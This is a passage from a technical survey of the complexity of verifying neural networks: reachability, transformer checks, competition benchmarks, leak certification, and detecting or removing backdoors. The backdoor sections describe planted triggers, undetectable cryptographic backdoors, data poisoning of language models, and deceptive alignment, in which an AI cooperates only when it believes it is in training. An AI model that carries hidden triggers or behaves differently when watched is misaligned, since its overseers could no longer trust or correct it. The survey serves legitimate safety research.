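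They also studied bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. If the network is stored in a low-precision format, reachability is again NP-complete. If the network has exact weights and the query separately states how many bits to use, reachability becomes PSPACE-complete, at least for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent size. In this setting, a query can specify a million bits per number with only seven digits. The exact complexity for general floating-point arithmetic is open.

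Alsmann and colleagues attribute the PSPACE-hardness of verification to the richer specifications, although in their own results it depends on both those specifications and a separately stated number of bits. Many readers of a 2021 paper by Henzinger and co-authors had attributed it to rounding itself. Rounding can still change the answer to a query, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the rounded network that runs.

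Making networks narrow doesn't make verification much easier either. A ReLU network with one unit per layer is easy to verify because it computes a monotone function with polynomially many linear pieces. But Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that verification is already NP-complete with four units per layer, even if the only input is one number between 0 and 1. The complexity for two or three units per layer is still unknown.

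The reduction packs a whole assignment into the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "u true, v false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the codes, where a continuous function can change from one value to the other. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so the network also includes a part that outputs zero only near valid ones.

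Verification is even harder when a network runs in a loop, as a neural controller does when it steers a machine step by step. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied whether a width-4 network repeatedly fed its own output can reach a forbidden state within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, which allows an algorithm time polynomial in T itself. If T is written in ordinary digits, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates. With no limit on the number of steps, these networks can simulate any computer program, so the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

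The same paper covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, for which exact verification involves equations with exponentials. Whether any algorithm can solve these equations in general depends on unproved hypotheses. If the query allows a small tolerance, the problem is NP-complete at width 6.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which read sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention to combine information from different positions. The simplest reachability question about a transformer is whether any text makes it output "accept". *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this question for encoders, which read a whole text and give one verdict, as a content filter might. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head copies from exactly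 one position.

| Transformer | Length of text | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder that attends only to the top-scoring positions, exact arithmetic | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same | At most n, in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same | At most n, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder with a fixed number of bits per value | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
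| One position per attention head, fixed precision | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Unlike NP-hardness, hardness for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption. Bergsträßer and colleagues attribute the high complexity to how much a small transformer can express. A transformer of size roughly N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and the shortest text it accepts may be about that long.

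Real models have a maximum text length, so the rows with a limit describe them better. Even with a limit, small models are hard to check. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that checking whether a transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete with two attention layers and one head in each.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a transformer that writes out reasoning of unlimited length before answering will ever reach a given answer. This follows from *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which proved that transformers with the usual softmax attention can carry out any computation if the number of intermediate steps is unlimited. Capping the length of the reasoning makes the question decidable, but a brute-force check then has to run the model to the end on every permitted input.

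### Are the hard cases rare?

All of these results concern worst cases, and nobody trains a network to encode a logical formula. Perhaps the hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which a little noise would destroy. One way to test this idea is smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's average running time when random noise is added to the numbers in a problem instance chosen by an adversary. It has explained why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

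*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a negative result for neural networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1. It adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then clips the results to the range from −2 to 2 and rounds them. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no verifier that always answers correctly has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few computer scientists expect it to contain NP.

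Wurm's network would not be enough to prove this. Its output is m if all clauses can be true and may be m − 1 if they cannot. The combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights, so in a large network it could easily mask this difference of 1.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which says that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine tenths of them can. The reduction uses a network whose largest possible output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true together, which is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 3m/10 for the second. A threshold of 19m/60 lies halfway between these values, m/60 from each. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it stays below m/60 except with probability at most e^(−m/8). The noisy network's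 largest output therefore almost always falls on the same side of the threshold as the original's, so a fast verifier for noisy networks could distinguish the two kinds of formula.

This shows that hardness doesn't always depend on delicate coincidences. But an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard typical trained networks are to check. Soltanalian notes that it also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when there are few inputs, when training has produced wide margins, or when few units can switch between active and inactive on the allowed inputs.

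### How verifiers search

Practical verifiers do much the same as the membership proof, except that they have to search for the right pattern instead of guessing it. They save work by computing bounds. If a unit's weighted sum cannot change sign over the allowed inputs, the unit is stable and its bit is already known. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe three main techniques:

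- *Interval bound propagation* computes a lowest and highest value for each unit, layer by layer. It is cheap but forgets how values depend on each other. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ lies between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4.
- *Linear bound propagation*, as in the CROWN method, bounds each unit by straight lines and traces these back to the inputs. If a unit's weighted sum z ranges from L < 0 to H > 0, its output is at most H(z − L)/(H − L). The lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.
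- *Branch and bound* splits a query that the bounds cannot settle, usually by assuming first that some unit is active and then that it is inactive. It computes new bounds for each half and continues until it has a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The four-clause network illustrates all three. Suppose u and v lie between 0 and 1, and outputs of 4 or more are forbidden. Interval propagation treats the two units of each clause as independent and only shows that the output is at most 8. Linear bounds lower this to 4, which is still forbidden. Over the whole range, the best linear upper bounds for u⁺ and u⁻ are u and 1 − u. These are the values of the literals in the unclamped network, which reaches 4 at u = v = ½.

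One split, at u = ½, finishes the proof. If u ≤ ½, then u⁺ = 0, so the first two clauses have the values v⁺ and v⁻. Their upper lines, v and 1 − v, add up to 1, and the other two clauses add at most 2, so the total is at most 3. The case u ≥ ½ is symmetrical. The verifier checks two cases instead of four assignments, but on harder formulas the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

The first two techniques run in polynomial time but may return "unknown". Branch and bound always gives an answer if it has enough time, at least for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. Modern verifiers process thousands of cases at once on graphics processors (GPUs).

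### What the 2026 competition tested

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP compares these tools on shared benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

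| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. Some VGGNet16 queries vary a single pixel and others vary all of them. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet their designers had to simplify them to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each query, the verifier has 100 seconds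 to determine whether changing every pixel by at most 1/255 can change the classification.

The benchmarks don't represent typical queries either. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample or simple linear bounds gave a proof, so its scores understate how often a verifier would succeed on a random image.

Some of the other queries may be fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting cases, came ninth. However, it entered every benchmark while several lower-ranked tools skipped some, so its rank partly reflects coverage.

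Rounding also caused problems with scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. Small errors in the output were still allowed, but a counterexample with such an error could no longer be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

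### The distance to language models

Language models have billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the transformers in the competition, so memory is one obstacle to verifying them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. By splitting the weights across two GPUs, they reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, and completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. During branch and bound, though, the adjustable slopes for individual units took up most of the memory, and their method doesn't split those slopes across GPUs.

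Even with more memory, the range of allowed inputs would remain a problem. The image queries cover small regions around one picture, where most units are likely to be stable. A safety query about a language model might cover every text of up to 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of these, and they don't lie close to any single example. Bounds over all of them would probably leave most units undecided. A proof about small changes to one prompt seems more realistic, but it wouldn't cover a jailbreak worded in a completely different way.

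### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. One method computes interval or linear bounds during training and penalises outputs that the bounds cannot rule out, which favours weights that give tight bounds. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks were trained this way with CROWN bounds. Their designers then removed the images that CROWN alone could verify, to make the benchmark harder.

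Such training does not contradict the hardness results, which concern ReLU networks as a class. If only k units are undecided on the allowed inputs, a verifier has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs. With 20 undecided units, that is about a million programs, however many stable units the network has. The query is therefore tractable when k is at most about the logarithm of the network's size.

It is hard to judge from the competition how much this reduces accuracy. One of the two vision transformers was trained with a small interval penalty, and it classifies 62.2% of images correctly, compared with 59.8% for the other. But it also has an extra layer, divides images into smaller patches and was trained against smaller pixel changes, so comparing the two doesn't show how the penalty itself affected accuracy.

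The benefit is also specific to the property used in training. Tight bounds for pixel changes of 1/255 do not imply tight bounds for larger changes or for a different query. Developers would have to decide before training which outputs to rule out and on which inputs.

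## Checking for backdoors, information leaks and weight faults

Reachability has one unknown, the input, and one quantifier. Most other queries in the catalogue have more unknowns or mix "there is" with "for every". Wurm classified these queries for ReLU networks as follows.

| Query | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Interval property, equivalence | ∀ input | co-NP-complete |
| Non-interference, monotonicity, counterfactual fairness, inversion | ∀ inputs | co-NP-complete |
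| Trigger, finite set of values | ∃ trigger ∀ input | Σ2-complete |
| Trigger, real values | ∃ trigger ∀ input | in Σ2 |
| Universal vulnerability | ∀ input ∃ change | in Π2 |
| Output indistinguishability | ∀ input ∃ input | in Π2 |
| Watermark removal, weights of limited length | ∃ network ∀ input | in Σ2 |
| Repair, finite set of weight values | ∃ weights ∀ input | in Σ2 |
| Repair, real weights | ∃ weights ∀ input | in ∃∀ℝ |
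| Weight fault | ∃ weights ∃ input | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Weight safety | ∀ weights ∀ input | ∀ℝ-complete |

Π2 is the complement of Σ2 and contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that...". ∀ℝ is the complement of ∃ℝ, and ∃∀ℝ is one quantifier alternation above ∃ℝ. An entry that begins with "in" gives only an upper limit, so the query may be easier. Wurm conjectures that output indistinguishability, watermark removal and both kinds of repair are complete for their classes.

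### Comparing two copies of a network

A tool that checks whether two networks are equivalent can also check non-interference, the requirement that secret features have no effect on the output. To check the toy filter, whose secret bit is d, we add a fifth input d′ and make two copies of the filter. Both copies read a, b and c, but the first also reads d and the second reads d′ instead. The copies compute the same function of all five inputs exactly when the secret bit has no effect on the filter's output. These two copies are not equivalent, because the filter's output depends on d.

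The same construction works for any network and only doubles its size, so non-interference is no harder than equivalence. It is also co-NP-hard. The clause-counting network from the previous section has an output M that reaches the number of clauses, m, only if the formula is satisfiable. The unit g = max(0, M − (m − 1)) is therefore zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise takes both 0 and 1 as values. If all inputs are secret, non-interference means the output is constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

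The hardness proofs for monotonicity and counterfactual fairness use small additions to g. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and changes the output to max(0, g − t). Raising t can lower this output only if g is positive for some input.

The hardness result for inversion is less informative. Inversion is the query of whether all inputs with outputs in a set B lie close together. The proof adds an input t that the network ignores. If some x gives an output in B, then so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are far apart. If no x does, the condition holds trivially. The hardness therefore comes from determining whether any input reaches B, and outputs that never occur pose no privacy risk. Wurm leaves open whether the query is still hard when some input is known to reach B.

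Wurm also asks whether any version of non-interference is useful for trained networks and still in co-NP. The tolerant version described earlier, in which outputs may differ by at most δ when the public features agree, seems to qualify. It is in co-NP because it has only universal quantifiers, and the unit g with δ = ½ shows that it is co-NP-hard.

### Leaks from language models

Developers of a language model may have a narrower worry, such as whether any prompt makes it reveal a particular password. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* covers this question for any model and leak detector that run in polynomial time. If the model's output is deterministic, finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete and certifying that no permitted prompt leaks is co-NP-complete.

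Designing a defence is harder. It requires deciding whether some modification of limited size prevents every leak while preserving a given list of harmless outputs. This problem is Σ2-complete, because each candidate modification needs its own certificate. If developers instead choose from a short list of modifications, the problem is back in co-NP.

Certification takes polynomial time for one restricted kind of transformer. Its early layers combine only nearby tokens, within windows that grow at most logarithmically with the length of the text. A single global attention head then averages over the whole text and chooses between two outputs. An algorithm can move through the text while keeping track of only the last few tokens. Exact certification is co-NP-complete with two global heads in one layer, and ordinary language models have many more.

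Testing a sample of prompts takes less compute but can miss many leaks. The same paper planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of these combinations.

### Why triggers are harder than robustness

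A trigger query tests whether some patch, written over a fixed set of input features, forces a chosen output whatever the other features are. If the patch has finitely many possible values, the query is in Σ2, because one can guess the patch, and the remaining question of whether every input with that patch gets the chosen output is in co-NP.

The hardness proof reuses the clause-counting network but splits its variables into two groups, one set by the patch and the other by the input. The network outputs M and the constant m − ½, and its decision is the target one when M is smaller. A patch is therefore a trigger exactly when it makes the formula false for every choice of the remaining variables. Deciding whether such a patch exists is a standard Σ2-complete problem.

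For example, suppose the clauses are (u OR v), (u OR NOT v) and (NOT u OR v), the patch sets u, and the constant output is 2.5. If u = 0, the first two clauses cannot both be true, so M is at most 2 for every v and the model always makes the target decision. This makes u = 0 a trigger. If u = 1, the input v = 1 gives M = 3 and the model does not make the target decision, so u = 1 is not a trigger.

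This result separates backdoor detection from robustness checking. A robustness check determines whether every small change to an input leaves the decision the same, which is a co-NP problem. If a scanner could settle every trigger query with polynomially many such checks, the query would belong to P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time when each NP question can be answered in a single step. Since every problem in Σ2 reduces to the trigger query, all of Σ2 would then belong to P^NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class, which few computer scientists expect.

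The argument depends on the patch being large. If a patch covers k features with g possible values each, a scanner can check each of the gᵏ possible patches. The single bit d in the toy filter needs only two checks, but a 3 × 3 patch of pixels with 256 grey levels has about 5 × 10²¹ possible contents. Practical scanners therefore search for triggers heuristically, and a failed search doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

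### Triggers with real values

Many scanners let the trigger take real values so that they can follow gradients. The hardness proof then fails, because the clause-counting network gives both u and NOT u the value 0 at u = ½, which lets an attacker avoid choosing a truth value. Wurm's example is essentially the single clause (u OR NOT u), which is true for u = 0 and for u = 1, so neither is a trigger. But at u = ½, M is 0, which is below the threshold of ½, so the network outputs the target decision.

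Wurm leaves open whether the real-valued query is Σ2-hard. Penalizing values between 0 and 1 appears to settle this question. For each patch feature, let p be its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1 if it lies between them, and zero otherwise. ReLU units can compute p, and the modified network adds 2m·p to M for each patch feature.

If the rounded version of a real-valued patch leaves the formula satisfiable, some choice of the remaining variables makes all m clauses true. With the original patch and the same choice, each clause falls short of 1 by at most 2p for one of the patch features, so M falls short of m by at most 2m times the largest p. The penalty makes up for this shortfall, and the target decision still loses. A real-valued patch can therefore be a trigger only if its rounded version is one, so the real-valued query is also Σ2-complete. In the one-clause example, u = ½ now gives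 0 + 2 × ½ = 1, which is above the threshold.

The real-valued query can still give a different answer from the finite one on a particular network. Wurm suggests this might explain why scanners often report triggers that nobody planted, but the only example so far is a network built for the purpose.

### When the weights are unknown

A network of identity units, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged, computes a linear function, so reachability and equivalence can be decided in polynomial time. If the weights are also unknown, the weight-fault query becomes ∃ℝ-complete even for these networks.

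If two identity units in a row use the same stored weight w, and the first receives the constant input 1, their outputs are w and w². If a fault can move w anywhere between 1 and 2, the second output is exactly 2 only when w is √2. With more layers, a network can build more complicated polynomials, and linear programming no longer applies.

Wurm's proof starts from an ∃ℝ-complete problem about numbers between ½ and 2, where every constraint has the form x + y = z or x·y = 1. Each unknown number becomes a weight on a constant input of 1, so it appears as the value of a unit. Each constraint x + y = z becomes a linear condition on the outputs. For each constraint x·y = 1, the network applies a new weight q to both the constant input and x, which gives q and q·x. The query requires q = y and q·x = 1.

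The query stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the error allowed in each weight is tiny, shrinking as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights. More precise hardware therefore doesn't place the query in an easier class. Standard complete verifiers translate queries into linear constraints with some yes/no variables. They cannot handle this query by treating weights as extra variables because, as Wurm notes, no such translation of polynomial size exists unless ∃ℝ = NP.

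Training a network also means solving for weights, with the data fixed. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) established its complexity, and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extended the result to fully connected two-layer ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs. Wurm's theorem holds without an optimisation goal or a nonlinear activation, which suggests that these problems are so hard because weights are multiplied by activations.

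However, the theorem requires weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutional layers do. The complexity is open if the network uses each weight only once or if only one weight can be faulty. The theorem also assumes that errors can take any real value in a range, which fits analogue chips better than digital memory. If each stored weight can take only finitely many listed values, one can guess the faulty weights along with the activation pattern, and the query for ReLU networks is NP-complete, like ordinary reachability.

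### What should count as a backdoor?

A network that always gives the target output counts as having a trigger unless the query also requires a different output on some input without the trigger, as with the toy filter. Adding this condition doesn't change the complexity. The extra "there is" can join the one at the front, so the query stays in Σ2. To show hardness, we can add a feature w to the patch and the literal NOT w to every clause. Setting w = 0 makes every clause true, so the network is not constant, and a trigger has to set w = 1, which restores the original formula.

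Legitimate features that decide the output are a bigger problem. An email filter that blocks every message with a known malware link has a trigger for "block", and it is working as intended. Similar triggers also arise by accident. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, note that adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary image classifier answer "tennis ball" although nobody tampered with its training data. They also created a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats and keeping the correct labels. They conclude that without assumptions about the data, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

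Such accidental triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They also caused false positives in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection that trained 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme, often because detectors had picked up ordinary misclassifications. These findings explain unplanted triggers at least as well as Wurm's half-values do.

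The definition also misses some real backdoors. It requires a trigger to work on every allowed input, so an attacker could pass the check by making the trigger fail on one. Some TrojAI triggers worked only on one class of image or in one position, and others changed the colours of the whole image, which a small patch cannot do.

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, therefore use a success rate, asking whether a stamp of limited size can force the target output on at least, say, 90% of test images. If such a stamp exists, it works on all five images in a random group with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So if a verifier can prove for clearly more than 41% of random groups of five that no stamp works on the whole group, there is probably no such stamp. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 95 groups were enough for the target digit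 0. The method still found triggers in some supposedly clean networks, because a success rate does not exclude natural features.

To exclude honest features, a definition of a backdoor needs some account of what the model *should* do. One option is to require that the trigger be irrelevant to the correct answer, but for images and text this is difficult for the same reason as defining a stop sign by its pixels. Another is to use the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the feature whose presence in the training examples changes the model's behaviour most, and remove the examples that contain it. This requires access to the data and could also remove a strong natural feature. A third option is to compare the model with a clean reference version, but someone who has a trusted version of equal quality could use that instead. There is still no definition that excludes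 honest features and that an inspector can apply to the model alone.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For some training methods, this is true even if the tester can see the weights and the training data.

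This result and Wurm's don't imply each other. Wurm's Σ2-completeness result concerns the hardest networks in a class, so the backdoors that attackers actually plant might still all be easy to find. The cryptographic result shows that efficient tests cannot distinguish networks produced by a particular planting procedure from honestly trained ones, but it doesn't determine the worst-case complexity of the trigger query. It also needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because cryptography requires problems that are hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case.

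A defender may have an easier task if they only have to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
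4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

This definition avoids the problem of honest features by comparing f* with a clean function, although the defender never sees both. The choice of trigger x* must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. To win, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the given function's outputs, uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeats this several times. The defender raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the given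 function. The samples are small enough that most contain no input where f and f* differ.

This strategy runs in polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, although the only proven example is artificial. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. A program can translate any such circuit into a ReLU network gate by gate, so the same result holds for ReLU networks in general.

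Decision trees are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely, because the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose f and f* can disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs. If the trigger reaches depth r in f and depth s in f*, then f and f* disagree on every input that takes the same two paths, and these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺ˢ⁾ of all inputs. So r + s must be at least 40. Since r is almost always below 20, s must be above 20, and the defender can flag any input that reaches a depth above 20 in f*.

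Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. They are interested in such defences because they see backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it recognises that it is in training. Relearning the function is less promising against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A method that could detect how a model concludes that it is in training might work better.

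But such methods may be hard to find. In Boolean formulas, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values can fail to detect a backdoor. The paper gives a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, in which every combination at every gate occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Replies to the cryptographic results

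In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that attackers who can only poison training data have much less power. Suppose information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way.

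Experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This doesn't contradict the cryptographic results, which allow the attacker to manipulate the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko's defender also needs many examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and someone inspecting a new model may not have any triggers. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, and Kaneko states that detecting whether a model has a backdoor is a separate problem.

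Another response is to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that this is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors, using only the model's outputs. The correct labels must have a suitable mathematical structure. According to Christiano and colleagues, one of the results covers correct labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The correct behaviour of a language model probably does not have such a structure.

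Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew, though the programme's language models had at most 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues still consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also found no way to be certain that a model is clean after an attempt to remove a backdoor.

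## Choosing a model class whose decisions can be explained quickly

Most of the hardness results so far concern ReLU networks as a class, so a developer who is free to use another kind of model may be able to avoid them. Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks with decision diagrams and perceptrons on several questions about a model's output on one input x, including these:

- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most k features of x change the output?
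- *Check sufficient reason*: is a given set of features a sufficient reason for the output on x?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: does the output on x have a sufficient reason with at most k features?

Many authors call a sufficient reason an *abductive explanation*. They call a set of features whose change can alter the output a *contrastive explanation*.

The toy filter allows a confirmed, sandboxed action that needs no credentials and comes without the code word (a = b = 1, c = d = 0). Changing a, b or c alone blocks this action, so the minimum change is one feature. For the same reason, the smallest sufficient reason must include all three, {a, b, c}. It can leave out d, because the filter would also allow the action if d were 1. If the same action comes with the code word (d = 1), {d} is a sufficient reason, as before, and blocking the action takes two changes, one to d and one to a, b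 or c.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ2-complete |

The diagrams in this table never test a feature twice on the same path, and they include decision trees as a special case. ReLU networks are the hardest class in every row, which agrees with the usual ranking. But perceptrons aren't easier than diagrams for every query, because counting is easier for diagrams.

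### How the fast algorithms work

For a perceptron, the *importance* of a feature is its weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if the feature is 0. With the code word, the filter's weighted sum is 5 and its threshold is 2. Feature d has importance 3, and a, b and c each have importance 1. An algorithm can find the minimum change by changing the most important features first. Changing d lowers the sum to 2, which still meets the threshold, and changing a as well lowers it to 1. No other pair of changes could lower the sum further, because each feature contributes independently of the others. The same ordering gives the smallest sufficient reason, by the method described earlier.

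For a decision diagram, the algorithm works upwards from the outputs. An output gets the value 0 if it differs from the current decision and infinity if it doesn't. Each test gets the smaller of its two branches' values, after 1 is added to the branch that x does not follow. With the code word, the tests on c, b and a each get 1. The test on d gets 2, since its 1-branch leads only to "allow" and its 0-branch has the value 1 + 1. This works because no path tests a feature twice, so the algorithm never counts a change twice or requires contradictory values. Checking a sufficient reason is even simpler. One deletes the branches that contradict the fixed features and sees whether all the outputs still reachable agree.

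The hardness proofs for ReLU networks use the gate-by-gate translation of formulas into networks. The proof for minimum change starts from vertex cover. Given a graph, the network has one input per node and outputs 1 if every edge has at least one end set to 1. The all-zeros input gives 0, and changing k inputs gives 1 exactly when those k nodes touch every edge. The proof for checking a sufficient reason uses the empty set, which is a sufficient reason exactly when the output is constant, so the check can determine whether a formula is always true.

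### Why smallest reasons are hard to find, even in a tree

People usually consider decision trees easy to explain because anyone can read off the path that an input follows. The features on that path are always a sufficient reason, but they may not be the smallest one. If the filter tested for the code word last, for example, the path could include all four features, although d alone suffices.

The smallest reason is hard to find. Each leaf whose output differs from the current decision has a list of the features on its path that have a different value in x. If all the features on a list are free to change, the input can reach that leaf, so a set is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every list. With the code word, the filter's lists are {d, a}, {d, b} and {d, c}, so {d} is enough. Without it, they are {a}, {b} and {c}, so all three features are necessary.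 The shortest list is the minimum change, which is easy to find, but finding a smallest set that overlaps every list is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

Small trees cannot produce arbitrary lists, so hardness still needs a proof. Barceló and colleagues prove it using the problem of finding k nodes in a directed graph without loops such that every other node has an edge coming in from one of them. Their tree has a blocking leaf for each node, and that leaf's list contains the node and all nodes with edges into it. A sufficient reason with k features then corresponds exactly to a solution with k nodes.

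For ReLU networks, the hardness proof starts from a formula that is an OR of several ANDs. The problem is to decide whether k of the conditions in a given AND, t, are enough to make the whole formula true. Christopher Umans had proved this problem Σ2-complete. Translating it directly into a network would fail, because a sufficient reason might also use variables that don't appear in t. Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 copies of the formula, give each copy its own version of those outside variables, and require all copies to be true. A reason with only k features has to leave out the outside variables of at least one copy, so in that copy it can rely only on conditions from t.

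### Shallow and deep networks

The complexity classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs work even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues found a difference by treating the number of changed features, k, as a small parameter. They used the classes W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which are based on increasingly deep circuits of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

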